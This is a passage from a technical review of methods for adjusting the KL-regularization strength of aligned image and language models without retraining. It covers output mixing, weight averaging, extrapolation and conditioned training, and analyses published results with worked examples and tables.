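DeRaDiff, which Manujith and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, follows DeRa more directly. DeRa applies the geometric mixture to one token at a time, and DeRaDiff applies it to one denoising step at a time. Each model's step is a Gaussian, and a product of powers of Gaussians is another Gaussian, so the normalizing integral has a simple solution. If the reference step has mean μ_ref and variance σ_ref², and the aligned step has mean μ_aligned and variance σ_aligned², the new step satisfies

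1/σ_new² = (1−λ)/σ_ref² + λ/σ_aligned²

μ_new = σ_new²·[ (1−λ)·μ_ref/σ_ref² + λ·μ_aligned/σ_aligned² ]

Manujith and colleagues limit their theorem to λ between 0 and 1. They warn that the new variance may not be positive for λ above 1, because 1−λ is then negative. They give this as a reason why extrapolation produces worse results.

However, this problem can't arise in their setup. Their theorem gives both steps the same variance σ², which comes from the noise schedule and not from the network. The first equation then becomes 1/σ_new² = (1−λ+λ)/σ² = 1/σ², so the variance is unchanged for every λ. The second becomes

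μ_new = (1−λ)·μ_ref + λ·μ_aligned

For example, if the reference model's mean for some entry of the image is 0.2 and the anchor's is 0.5, the new mean is 0.35 at λ = 0.5 and 0.8 at λ = 2. The new variance would be invalid only if the models learn their own variances and the anchor's is at least λ/(λ−1) times the reference model's, or at least twice as large at λ = 2. The poor results above λ = 1 must therefore have another cause.

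### The shared procedure

The mean of a denoising step is a fixed multiple of the current image minus a fixed multiple of the predicted noise. Mixing means, scores or noise predictions with the same λ therefore gives the same result, and all three methods come down to one procedure:

1. Start from an image of pure noise.
2. Give the current image, its noise level and the prompt to both models, and apply ordinary guidance to each.
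3. Combine the two noise predictions as (1−λ)·ε_ref + λ·ε_aligned, where ε is the predicted noise.
4. Use the combined prediction to take one denoising step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image is clean.

With guidance, each step takes four forward passes instead of two. Testing one value of λ on 500 prompts with 50 steps takes 100,000 passes, about 0.3% of the compute of a full-length Diffusion-DPO run on SDXL.

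### The order of noising and mixing

The exact method would mix the two distributions of clean images first, then use the scores of the noised mixture. The procedure above mixes the distributions after noise has been added, which gives a different result.

Suppose each "image" is a single number. The reference model draws it from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and the anchor from one with mean 0 and variance 1. The geometric mixture combines the inverse variances, so at λ = 2 the exact mixture has an inverse variance of 2/1 − 1/4 = 1.75, or a variance of 0.57. Adding noise with a variance of 4 raises the variance to 4.57.

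Adding the noise first gives variances of 8 and 5. Mixing them gives an inverse variance of 2/5 − 1/8 = 0.275, or a variance of 3.64. The mixed score corresponds to too narrow a distribution, so it pulls samples too strongly toward zero.

The effect on the finished samples depends on the sampler. A stochastic sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, while a deterministic one adds none after the start. Both produce the same distribution with a single perfect model, but not with a mixture. The table gives the variance of the finished samples, assuming perfect networks and very many small steps.

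| λ | Exact mixture | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.004 |

The deterministic result is 4^(1−λ), and the stochastic one is (4 − 4^(2−2λ))/(6λ − 3), with a limit of 1.85 at λ = 0.5. In this example, interpolation leaves the samples too close to the reference model, and extrapolation takes them too far from it. The stochastic sampler's error is smaller in both cases. Cheng and colleagues and Manujith and colleagues use stochastic samplers, while RLG's published algorithm is deterministic. The same λ can therefore approximate different regularization strengths in different software, even with the same mixing rule.

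The error would disappear if alignment shifted the Gaussian without changing its width. Adding noise would then widen both distributions equally, and the mixture would have the right mean and variance at every noise level.

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model to choose actions for an agent, such as a robot, from recorded behavior. Its method, CFGRL, labels each recorded action as good or bad and trains one network to work with or without the label. Mixing the outputs with and without the label in different proportions adjusts how strongly the agent prefers good actions, so a single training run replaces a sweep over a regularization setting.

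Frans and colleagues found that varying the mixing weight could improve performance in one version of CFGRL, even though in theory it should have no effect as long as it is positive. In this version, a clean action is labeled good with a probability of either 0 or 1, and raising either number to a positive power, as the mixing weight does, leaves it unchanged. Noise explains at least part of the improvement. A noisy action could have come from a good or a bad action, so its probability of being good lies between 0 and 1, and raising that probability to a power changes it.

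### A test with two peaks

The RLG paper tests its claim about β/λ on a one-dimensional problem with a known answer. The reference model draws 70% of its samples from a Gaussian with mean −2.5 and variance 0.25, and 30% from one with mean 2.5 and variance 0.49. The reward is 0.1x, which favors the right-hand peak. The researchers trained a flow-matching model at β = 0.3, then sampled with several mixing weights. In plots, the resulting distributions closely matched the exact optima.

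This test can't detect much of the error from the order of noising and mixing. At very high noise, the score depends on the clean distribution almost entirely through its mean. The mixed score therefore steers samples toward (1−λ) times the reference mean plus λ times the anchor's mean. Calculating both that value and the exact mean, for an anchor that reached its optimum, gives the following:

| λ | Exact share in the right-hand peak | Exact mean | Mean implied by the mixed score at high noise |
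|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 70% | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 93% | 2.45 | 3.25 |

Interpolation is almost exact here. At λ = 2, the early steps move samples toward 3.25, which is beyond the center of the right-hand peak at 2.83. Later steps pull them back into the peak, so the finished distribution still looks about right. The correct share of samples on the right is 93%, so any excess there is at most 7 percentage points, which is hard to see in a plot.

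According to the paper, sampling with mixed scores isn't guaranteed to produce the intended distribution, a limitation shared by ordinary guidance. Several of the paper's anchors were trained with GRPO, which has a different optimum from the standard objective, so β/λ has no exact meaning for them.

### Correcting the samples

As with DeRa, importance weighting can correct the error in principle. With a stochastic sampler, the normalizing integral at each step equals

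exp( λ(λ−1)·‖μ_aligned − μ_ref‖² / (2σ²) )

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences over all entries of the image. Multiplying these values over all the steps gives a weight for each finished image. If the anchor reached its optimum, images weighted in this way follow the distribution for β/λ.

None of the three methods uses this correction, and it may be impractical for large models. An image has thousands of entries and passes through dozens of steps, so the exponents could be large and a few images could get nearly all the weight. A low effective sample size would still be a useful warning of this, as it is for DeRa.

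### Comparisons with retrained models

Cheng and colleagues tested DB-KLA on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained an anchor with DPOK at β = 0.1, using ImageReward as the reward and 25 prompts describing colored objects. They also trained separate models at other regularization strengths and compared them with DB-KLA with λ from 0.2 to 2, which approximates strengths from 0.5 down to 0.05. On 1,000 new prompts of the same kind, DB-KLA's average reward closely followed that of the retrained models.

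The experimental conditions favored DB-KLA. Cheng and colleagues used a small set of prompts partly because training on it converges reliably, as the theory assumes. With an anchor from a shorter training run, DB-KLA could predict the results of retraining as poorly as DeRa did for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

DeRaDiff was tested more extensively. Manujith and colleagues trained SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO at six regularization strengths: 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000. They used each model in turn as the anchor to approximate the other five. This gave 30 comparisons per base model, half with λ below 1 and half with λ above 1. Each comparison used 500 prompts and three automatic measures: PickScore, HPS v2 (another estimate of human preference) and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

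The next table shows the average absolute difference between DeRaDiff and the retrained model, as a percentage of the average score.

| Base model and measure | λ below 1 | λ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, PickScore | 0.15% | 2.13% |
| SDXL, HPS v2 | 0.26% | 1.39% |
| SDXL, CLIP | 0.43% | 1.34% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 0.33% | 1.04% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPS v2 | 0.43% | 0.86% |
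| Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIP | 0.45% | 2.07% |

Interpolation was more accurate in every row. The averages for λ above 1 include some extreme cases, such as the λ = 20 needed to imitate β = 500 from an anchor at 10,000. The median PickScore error on SDXL was lower, at 1.33%.

The errors above λ = 1 were also mostly in one direction. On SDXL, DeRaDiff's PickScore was on average 2.0% below the retrained model's, a gap almost as large as the average absolute error. DeRaDiff therefore made weak regularization look worse than it was. We would expect this if mixing noisy distributions takes the samples too far from the reference model, as in the Gaussian example with a single peak. Errors in the anchor, which extrapolation magnifies, could have the same effect.

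Percentages of the average score make the method look more accurate than it is, because the scores hardly vary between strengths. The PickScores for SDXL with the anchor at β = 2,000 show this:

| Target β | λ | Retrained model | DeRaDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.2313 | 0.2313 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 |
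| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |

A simple baseline is to assume that every other model scores the same as the anchor, 0.2313. For the three larger strengths, this baseline is off by 0.12% on average, and DeRaDiff by 0.10%. For β = 1,000, the baseline is much more accurate than DeRaDiff. DeRaDiff is more accurate on HPS v2, where its average error for the three larger strengths is 0.21%, against 0.39% for the baseline. On CLIP, neither is clearly more accurate.

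These results show that interpolation introduces no large errors of its own. They are weaker evidence that it captures the differences between regularization strengths, because those differences were so small at β = 1,000 and above. Manujith and colleagues note that an individual image may look different from the retrained model's even when the average scores are close.

### Undoing reward hacking

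The weakly regularized anchors that allow the most interpolation may already be reward hacking. Manujith and colleagues tested whether DeRaDiff can use such an anchor to recover a model that does not reward hack. They used SDXL models trained at β = 250, 500 and 750, whose images had exaggerated contrast and color, to each approximate the model at β = 2,000.

They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from them. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. Each set contained images for 1,000 prompts.

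| Anchor β | λ | FID from the β = 2,000 model, anchor | FID from the β = 2,000 model, DeRaDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.125 | 72.98 | 50.71 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 61.61 | 47.13 |
| 750 | 0.375 | 50.04 | 48.43 |

DeRaDiff brought the most distorted anchor 30% closer to the healthy model, and all three anchors ended up at similar distances from it. It isn't clear how complete the recovery was, because FID is biased upward for small sets, and even two batches of 1,000 images from the same model would have an FID above zero. If that FID is about 45, the recovery was nearly complete, but if it is much lower, a large difference remains.

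The test also lacks a comparison with the unaligned reference model. At λ = 0.125, the mixture gives 87.5% of the weight to the reference model, which never learned to exploit the reward. Some of the improvement would therefore occur even if λ = 0.125 were a poor imitation of β = 2,000. Measuring the FID between the reference model and the β = 2,000 model would show how much the reference model contributes.

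### Results beyond the anchor

The main RLG experiments test whether mixing can improve on an existing aligned model, and don't include models retrained at β/λ. The researchers used public anchors and generated each image in 20 steps. The table shows the best result with λ above 1 for several tasks. PickScore is on a scale about 100 times larger here than in the DeRaDiff results. SPO is a preference-training method that compares images at individual denoising steps.

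| Anchor and measure | Reference | Anchor | Best above λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO, PickScore | 20.03 | 20.39 | 20.56 (λ = 2.4) |
| SDXL with SPO, PickScore | 21.66 | 22.69 | 22.71 (λ = 1.2) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with GRPO, PickScore | 21.75 | 23.29 | 23.59 (λ = 2.6) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with GRPO, GenEval | 64.4% | 93.2% | 94.4% (λ = 1.4) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with GRPO, accuracy of text in images | 54.3% | 88.6% | 93.0% (λ = 2.8) |
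| PrefPaint (fills in missing parts of images), preference score | 0.080 | 0.358 | 0.368 (λ = 1.4) |

Most of the gains beyond the anchor are small compared with those from alignment. The best λ varies from 1.2 to 2.8, so a developer has to search for it on each task. SDXL with SPO gained almost nothing, which suggests its anchor was already close to the best strength for that measure.

Some of the gains probably involve reward hacking. PickScore was the training reward for the Stable Diffusion 3.5 anchor in the third row. At λ = 1.8, the mixture beat this anchor on PickScore for 76% of prompts, but on ImageReward for only 54%. The mixture's average ImageReward fell from 1.41 at λ = 1.8 to 1.36 at λ = 2.8. In the text task, accuracy kept rising with λ while the aesthetic score fell from 5.20 at the anchor to 5.00 at λ = 2.8.

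Another experiment used anchors trained to make image files larger or smaller after JPEG compression. With the small-file anchor, the average file size was 0.45 times the reference model's at λ = 1 and 0.18 times at λ = 1.6. With the large-file anchor, the ratio rose from 1.35 at λ = 1 to 1.43 at λ = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at λ = 3.

At the exact optimum, the average reward can't fall as regularization weakens. The decline at λ = 3 may therefore mean that the mixture no longer imitated weaker regularization, either because of the approximation or because the anchor hadn't reached its optimum. The decline could also be chance, since each value comes from only 180 images.

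### Combining rewards without slower sampling

The same approach can combine models trained on different rewards. For example, to weight text matching and aesthetic quality equally, the sampler averages the predictions of the two aligned models. Cheng and colleagues call this DB-MPA. Manujith and colleagues derive a corresponding rule for DeRaDiff.

Running every model at each step makes sampling slower. For two rewards, DB-MPA took 11.11 seconds per image, compared with 5.46 for ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5. A faster version, DB-MPA-LS, took 5.64 seconds because it runs only one model at each step, chosen at random with probability equal to its weight.

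Random choice works because each denoising step changes the image only slightly, so the two models' changes average out over many steps. Cheng and colleagues prove that, as the steps become infinitely small, random choice gives exactly the same distribution of images as mixing the predictions. With a finite number of steps, the match is only approximate, and it should be worse when there are few steps. Random choice would not work the same way for language models, because each token is final and later tokens can't average it out.

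The next table gives results with equal weights. The first number is ImageReward, which measures text matching here, and the second is VILA, which measures aesthetic quality. Weight averaging combines the parameters of the two aligned models into a single model.

| Test | Reference | DB-MPA | DB-MPA-LS | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 1,000 color prompts | −0.22, −0.14 | 0.27, 0.21 | 0.31, 0.14 | −0.12, −0.04 |
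| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 700 GenEval-style prompts | −0.20, −0.04 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.19, 0.37 | −0.09, 0.21 |
| SDXL, one prompt | −1.05, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.55 | 0.20, 0.56 | −0.10, 0.27 |

On the color prompts, a model trained directly on the equally weighted reward scored 0.34 and 0.14 on the two rewards, an average of 0.24. DB-MPA had the same average, and DB-MPA-LS came close, at about 0.23. With weights of 80% and 20%, DB-MPA scored slightly lower than direct training, with 0.31 against 0.35 when aesthetics had the larger weight and 0.29 against 0.32 when text matching did. The SDXL result is much weaker evidence because both training and testing used the single prompt "an orange colored sandwich."

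The random method, DB-MPA-LS, also came close to DB-MPA when Cheng and colleagues used four rewards. The average improvement over the reference model was 0.41 for DB-MPA, 0.38 for DB-MPA-LS and 0.05 for weight averaging. DB-MPA runs four models at each step here, so DB-MPA-LS saves about three-quarters of the network computation.

Choosing at random which model runs each denoising step can work for interpolation, because the weights λ and 1−λ are then valid probabilities and the proof by Cheng and colleagues applies unchanged. They rule out random choice for changing the regularization strength because one of the weights may be negative, but that happens only for λ above 1. A developer could run the anchor on a fraction λ of the steps, chosen at random, and the reference model on the rest. This would imitate stronger regularization with about the normal amount of compute per image. Cheng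 and colleagues did not test this, so a developer would first need to check that it matches the ordinary mixture with a realistic number of steps.

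## Averaging model weights

Mixing outputs means running two models at every step. Averaging the models' weights avoids this. From the reference model and the anchor, a developer computes a new set of weights

θ = θ_ref + λ·(θ_aligned − θ_ref)

where θ stands for all the numbers a network learns, and then samples from this single network at normal speed. As with output mixing, values of λ below 1 interpolate and values above 1 extrapolate.

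Many developers align models with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep the original weights fixed and train a small correction to them. Each weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. Averaging the original and tuned weights gives W + λ·BA, so a developer only has to change the multiplier λ and doesn't need a second copy of the model. The multiplier has to apply to the product BA, because scaling both B and A by λ would scale the correction by λ².

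### Why small weight changes behave predictably

The geometric mixture is exactly the optimum at β/λ. Averaging weights only approximates this optimum, and the approximation works when the anchor's weights are close to the reference model's. Each logit then changes roughly in proportion to the change in the weights, so moving the weights a fraction λ of the way from the reference model to the anchor moves every logit about the same fraction. DeRa mixes the two models' logits in that proportion directly, so the two methods give nearly the same result.

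For larger changes, the averaged network's logit differs from the mixed logit by about

½·λ(λ−1)·δᵀHδ

where H contains the logit's second derivatives with respect to the weights. The factor in front is the same as in the error for mixed denoising steps, so extrapolation is again much riskier than interpolation.

A network whose output is the product of its two weights shows the effect. Suppose both weights are 1 in the reference model. If alignment raises both to 1.1, then at λ = 2 the averaged network outputs 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and mixing the outputs gives 1.42. If alignment raises both to 2, the averaged network outputs 9 and mixing gives 7. Real networks multiply weights across dozens of layers, so the two methods may disagree after a large change. A developer can check whether they agree by running the averaged network on some existing responses and comparing its logits with the mixed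 ones.

Small changes also have a simple relationship to β. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the standard approximation for the KL divergence after a small weight change, ½·δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how strongly each change in the weights affects the output probabilities. The average reward rises by about gᵀδ, where g is its gradient. The change that maximizes gᵀδ − ½·β·δᵀFδ is

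δ = F⁻¹g/β

The best weight change is therefore proportional to 1/β, so multiplying it by λ gives the best change for β/λ. Under these conditions, averaging weights approximates retraining as closely as mixing outputs does.

But this assumes that training has converged. Take a network with a single weight and set F and g to 1. Gradient ascent from the reference model for a time t changes the weight by (1 − e^(−βt))/β, which gives the following:

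| Training time | Change at β = 0.1 | Change at β = 0.05 | Anchor at β = 0.1, scaled by λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 20.0 |

After a long training run, doubling the anchor's change in weight (λ = 2) reproduces the model trained at half the regularization strength β. After a short run, halving β hardly affects the weight, but λ = 2 still doubles the change, so the averaged model resembles one trained for about twice as long at the original β. This is probably also why DeRa overshot the retrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

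### How linear real training is

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how close to linear a model's changes are during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In 13 setups, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it fitted a straight line against the number of training steps for each weight and for the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of texts.

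R² was typically around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect fit. In one layer examined in detail, second-order effects were small compared with first-order ones. Both findings support the small-change argument, although an R² of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained.

The result may not carry over to DPO. For supervised fine-tuning, which like DPO trains on fixed responses, the typical fit for the weights was only about 0.4. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. They argue that a reward for the final answer gives little information about which tokens were good, so most of the signal cancels out over many updates, leaving a steady drift toward the most common successful patterns. Adding artificial noise to supervised fine-tuning raised the median fit from 0.43 to 0.58.

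### Interpolating toward the reference model

Weight averaging works for fine-tuned models because those that share a starting point often perform well everywhere along the straight line between their weights, a property called linear mode connectivity. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces one that doesn't work. The main experiments that apply weight averaging to alignment date from 2023 and 2024 and used models much weaker than current ones.

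Liu and colleagues compared averaged weights with mixed logits on Zephyr-7b, an open chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1. They varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and tested both methods on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. Averaging scored lower, but that doesn't prove it approximates retraining less accurately, since a model retrained at the same regularization strength might also have scored lower.

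In DRaFT, a 2023 method that trains an image generator directly on the gradient of a reward, scaling the adapter moves the model gradually between its reference and aligned versions. This gradual change makes λ a convenient control, but setting λ = 0.5 doesn't necessarily have the same effect as doubling β.

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, used interpolation to get more reward for a given amount of drift. Their procedure has three stages:

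1. Train two copies of the model with reinforcement learning, penalizing each for drifting from a moving average of its own past weights instead of from the reference model.
2. Merge the two copies.
3. Interpolate from the merged model back toward the starting model.

The result at λ = 0.3 can then serve as the starting model for another round.

The experiments used Gemma 7B, a Google model, with β = 0.1 and 9,000 training steps in the first round. The moving average matters because it gradually loosens the constraint. With an ordinary penalty toward the fixed reference model, the reward stalled at −0.62 for β = 0.1 and at −0.46 for β = 0.01. With no penalty, the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, mostly through reward hacking.

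Interpolating the merged model at λ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 cut the KL divergence proportionally more than the reward. The small-change approximation predicts this, because the reward gain is proportional to λ and the KL divergence to λ². At λ = 0.5, this gives half the reward gain and a quarter of the KL divergence. The ideal π_β follows the same pattern when regularization is strong, so this result alone does not show that averaging has a special advantage.

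More importantly, the interpolated models had higher reward at the same KL than any checkpoint from the two training runs. By definition, no model can beat the ideal π_β on reward at a given KL, so the training runs must not have reached the optimum. Merging up to five runs instead of two improved the results further.

Gemma also improved on measures other than the training reward. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral, a larger open model, it scored 0.18 after three rounds on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, compared with 0.07 for a single run with the moving-average penalty. A fourth and fifth round brought no further gain. The third-round model solved 66.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 55.6% for Google's own aligned version of Gemma.

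This procedure doesn't save training compute. Three rounds took 46,000 training steps and five took 66,000, while a sweep of six strengths at 9,000 steps each would take 54,000.

### A good model or an accurate forecast

Averaging can produce a good model that differs from the one training at β/λ would have given, as in the *WARP* results. If an averaged model has more reward than a training run reaches at the same KL, it's a better model to use, but a developer who used it to predict the results of retraining would be too optimistic. The moving-average penalty also means that the results no longer correspond to a value of β, because the formula for π_β requires a penalty toward one fixed reference model.

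Testing whether the imitation is accurate requires comparing the models' outputs, not their weights. The two copies in *WARP* had the same starting point, reward and β, and differed only in the order of the training prompts, yet the changes in their weights were almost perpendicular. A model retrained at β/λ would therefore be very unlikely to lie on the line between the reference model and the anchor, although it might behave much like a model that does.

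*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) found a similar mismatch between weights and outputs, where quite different weight changes can have similar effects on the text. Each of its 20 adapters for a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with a different automatic measure of text as its reward, such as readability or vocabulary variety. The weight changes were nearly perpendicular to one another, but the log-probability ratios to the reference model varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did.

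### Averaging models trained on different rewards

Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends averaging to several rewards. A developer trains one model per reward from the same starting weights, then averages the models' weights in the proportions a user prefers. Two rewards require two training runs, however many proportions the developer tries. Ramé and colleagues applied the method to tasks including summarization, image generation and simulated walking.

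Cheng and colleagues tested weight averaging as a baseline, and it raised the reward scores much less than mixing the denoising steps did. The two methods would have given nearly the same result if the weight changes had been small, so the gap suggests that these models had moved too far from the reference for the approximation to hold.

Hamidieh and colleagues describe adapter averaging as a heuristic that gets worse as the number of models grows. One reason is that averaging perpendicular weight changes shortens them. The average of two such changes of equal length is 71% as long as either one, and the average of 20 is 22% as long, so the merged model stays close to the reference model. Ramé and colleagues avoided this in *WARP* by merging with spherical interpolation, which keeps the original length. It gave higher rewards than a plain average, with slightly more drift from the reference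 model.

### Extrapolating past the anchor

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, tried values of λ above 1, a method they called ExPO. They tested it on 12 open language models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, already aligned with DPO or reinforcement learning. For each model they chose λ between 1.1 and 1.5, in steps of 0.1, using a separate reward model to rate answers to development prompts. This search needs only one 24-gigabyte GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model.

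All 12 models improved. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against GPT-4 rose by 0.9 to 10.1 percentage points. The gains were smaller, at 0.3 to 4.5 points, on a version of the benchmark that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. For the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, the gain fell from 10.1 points to 2.4 after this correction, so most of its apparent improvement probably came from longer answers. Gains on MT-Bench ranged from 0.02 to 0.66.

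The argument for ExPO is also first-order. If quality was still rising along the line from the reference model to the anchor when training stopped, going slightly past the anchor should raise it further. Either too large a β or too short a training run could leave this room for improvement, and a developer can't tell from better scores at λ = 1.2 which was the cause.

A controlled experiment shows how much the length of training matters. Zheng and colleagues trained Zephyr models with DPO on different shares of the same 61,000 preference pairs, then chose the best λ for each. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the reference model scored 8.7%.

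| Share of the data | Anchor | With extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

Extrapolating the weights of a model trained on a fifth of the data gave better results than ordinary training on all of it. The best λ here mostly made up for the missing training, so dividing β by λ would not give a sensible β for a full training run.

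The uneven gains also show that the direction of the weight change matters. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model trained on 40% of the data had learned to produce longer answers regardless of quality, since even slight extrapolation made its answers much longer without a lasting gain in reward. Training on the 20% share with a higher learning rate or for more epochs raised the anchor's reward but reduced the benefit of extrapolation.

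ExPO also works only with certain pairs of models. Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its fine-tuned version reduced the reward, and extrapolating between models with different pretrained origins produced a broken model. Using two separately trained versions of the same model gave no improvement. A developer who downloads an aligned model therefore needs the checkpoint its alignment training started from, which many companies don't release.

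### Extrapolating the training of reasoning models

In 2026, Wang and colleagues extrapolated the weights of reasoning models much further than in ExPO. As λ increased, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose and then fell. When they extrapolated from the starting weights and those from step 300, accuracy peaked near λ = 3, which corresponds to a predicted step 900. They then alternated real training with extrapolation. With 20 real steps for every 100 extrapolated ones, the model reached 38% accuracy after 180 real steps, while ordinary training took about 1,100 steps to do the same.

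Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, reduce the noise in the direction before extrapolating. Their method, RELEX, works on one weight matrix at a time:

1. Save the weights at every step of a short training run.
2. Find the single direction that accounts for most of the change.
3. Fit a straight line to the distance moved along that direction at each step.
4. Extend the line to a later step and use the predicted weights.

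The next table compares RELEX with simpler extrapolation after 15% to 20% of a 500-step GRPO run. It gives accuracy on MATH.

| Model | Untrained | Mixed logits | Plain weights | RELEX | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 48.2% | 64.9% | 70.4% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 64.0% | 79.2% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 73.9% | 81.8% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 88.5% |

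Extrapolating weights beat extrapolating logits on all three models, the opposite of the result on Zephyr. The larger extrapolation distance may explain the reversal. Predicting step 500 from step 75 corresponds to a λ of about 6.7, and mixing logits at such high values can make nonsensical tokens much more likely, with many chances for one to appear in a long chain of reasoning.

The ranking isn't settled, because Wang and colleagues had more success with logits. In their tests, extrapolating logits gave an average score of 46.7% on four math and coding benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training.

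Both papers predict the effect of more training, which differs from the effect of a smaller β. A run with a KL penalty eventually levels off near the optimum for its β, while a straight-line extrapolation continues indefinitely. When Wei and colleagues extrapolated the 8-billion-parameter model from its first 50 steps, accuracy fell from 86.2% at a predicted step 400 to 57.4% at step 750 and 22.7% at step 1,000, far below the untrained model. Extrapolating from the first 125 steps kept accuracy at 85.6% at step 1,000. But the longer window was worse for the 4-billion-parameter model, at 50.9% compared with 78.3%, so a developer can't know in advance how far it is safe to extrapolate.

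## Training one model to cover many strengths

Weight averaging works only if the models interpolated between the reference model and the anchor perform well, even though none of them was trained directly. A developer can instead train one network across a range of regularization strengths. In conditioned training, the network receives the strength β as an extra input, and each update uses a newly sampled value. After this single run, the user can change β without further training.

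### The objective

The conditioned model π(·|β) maximizes the usual objective, averaged over a distribution Q of strengths:

E_(β∼Q) [ E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π(·|β)‖π_ref) ]

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw β from Q.
2. Give β to the network along with the prompt.
3. Generate an output and compute its reward minus β times the penalty, or use labeled pairs and compute the DPO loss for that β.
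4. Update the weights, which all the strengths share.

If the network could behave independently at every β, maximizing the average would maximize each term, and the model would match the ideal model π_β at every strength. A real network has to trade accuracy at some strengths for accuracy at others. At a given β, the objective falls short of its maximum by β·KL(π‖π_β), so training minimizes the average of that quantity over Q. The same divergence from π_β therefore counts 100 times as much at β = 1 as at β = 0.01. A developer who cares most about weak regularization has to draw small values of β more often or rescale the loss.

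The general method comes from *You Only Train Once* (Dosovitskiy and Djolonga, 2020), which applied it to image compression and to variational autoencoders, an older kind of generative model. Many neural compressors needed a separate model for each balance between image quality and file size, as *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* (Dosovitskiy, 2020) explains. Training on randomly drawn loss coefficients produced a single compressor that covered a wide range of balances. *Multi-Rate VAE* later trained one autoencoder to cover a range of values for β, the weight on its KL penalty, using a second network that takes β and outputs suitable parameters for the autoencoder.

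### Conditioned Language Policy

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*, brought the idea to language model alignment. Their method, CLP, builds the dial out of weight averaging. At strength β, the network uses the weights

θ(β) = θ_ref + λ·(θ_learned − θ_ref), with λ = β_min/β

where β_min is the weakest regularization in the range. The paper states the rule in a different parameter, but converting it to β gives exactly the mixing weight of the geometric mixture. The difference from ordinary averaging is that training updates θ_learned at every λ, so the whole line between the two sets of weights has to work, and not only its end.

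CLP draws λ uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of the updates use a β between β_min and 2β_min, and only a tenth use a β above 10β_min. This split is appropriate because a strongly regularized model has little to learn.

The full version of CLP averages all the weights. A second version uses fewer resources by averaging only the attention layers and training the other weights to work at every strength. A third averages only the final layer, which produces the logits.

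One experiment varied β for a single reward, which combined factual consistency (90%) with similarity to a human-written summary (10%). The model was a T5 with 220 million parameters that summarized news articles. For comparison, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues ran DeRa with an anchor trained at the lowest β, about 0.01. All the methods had the same budget of 10,000 updates.

The full and attention-only versions of CLP moved smoothly from the reference model to the most strongly aligned one, and achieved about as much reward as DeRa at each KL divergence. The final-layer version traded reward against KL divergence less evenly. DeRa took nearly twice as long to generate summaries, because CLP averages the weights once and then runs a single network.

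The rule for λ also mattered. Setting λ = 1 − β/(1+β) instead made the strength control less effective. At β = 0.1, this rule puts the network 91% of the way to the learned weights, whereas the geometric mixture requires about 10%.

The experiment shows that CLP offers a good range of tradeoffs between reward and drift. It includes no models retrained at intermediate strengths, so it doesn't show that CLP set to β = 0.05 matches a model trained at β = 0.05. CLP's agreement with DeRa is indirect evidence of such a match, because DeRa tracked retrained T5 models in earlier tests.

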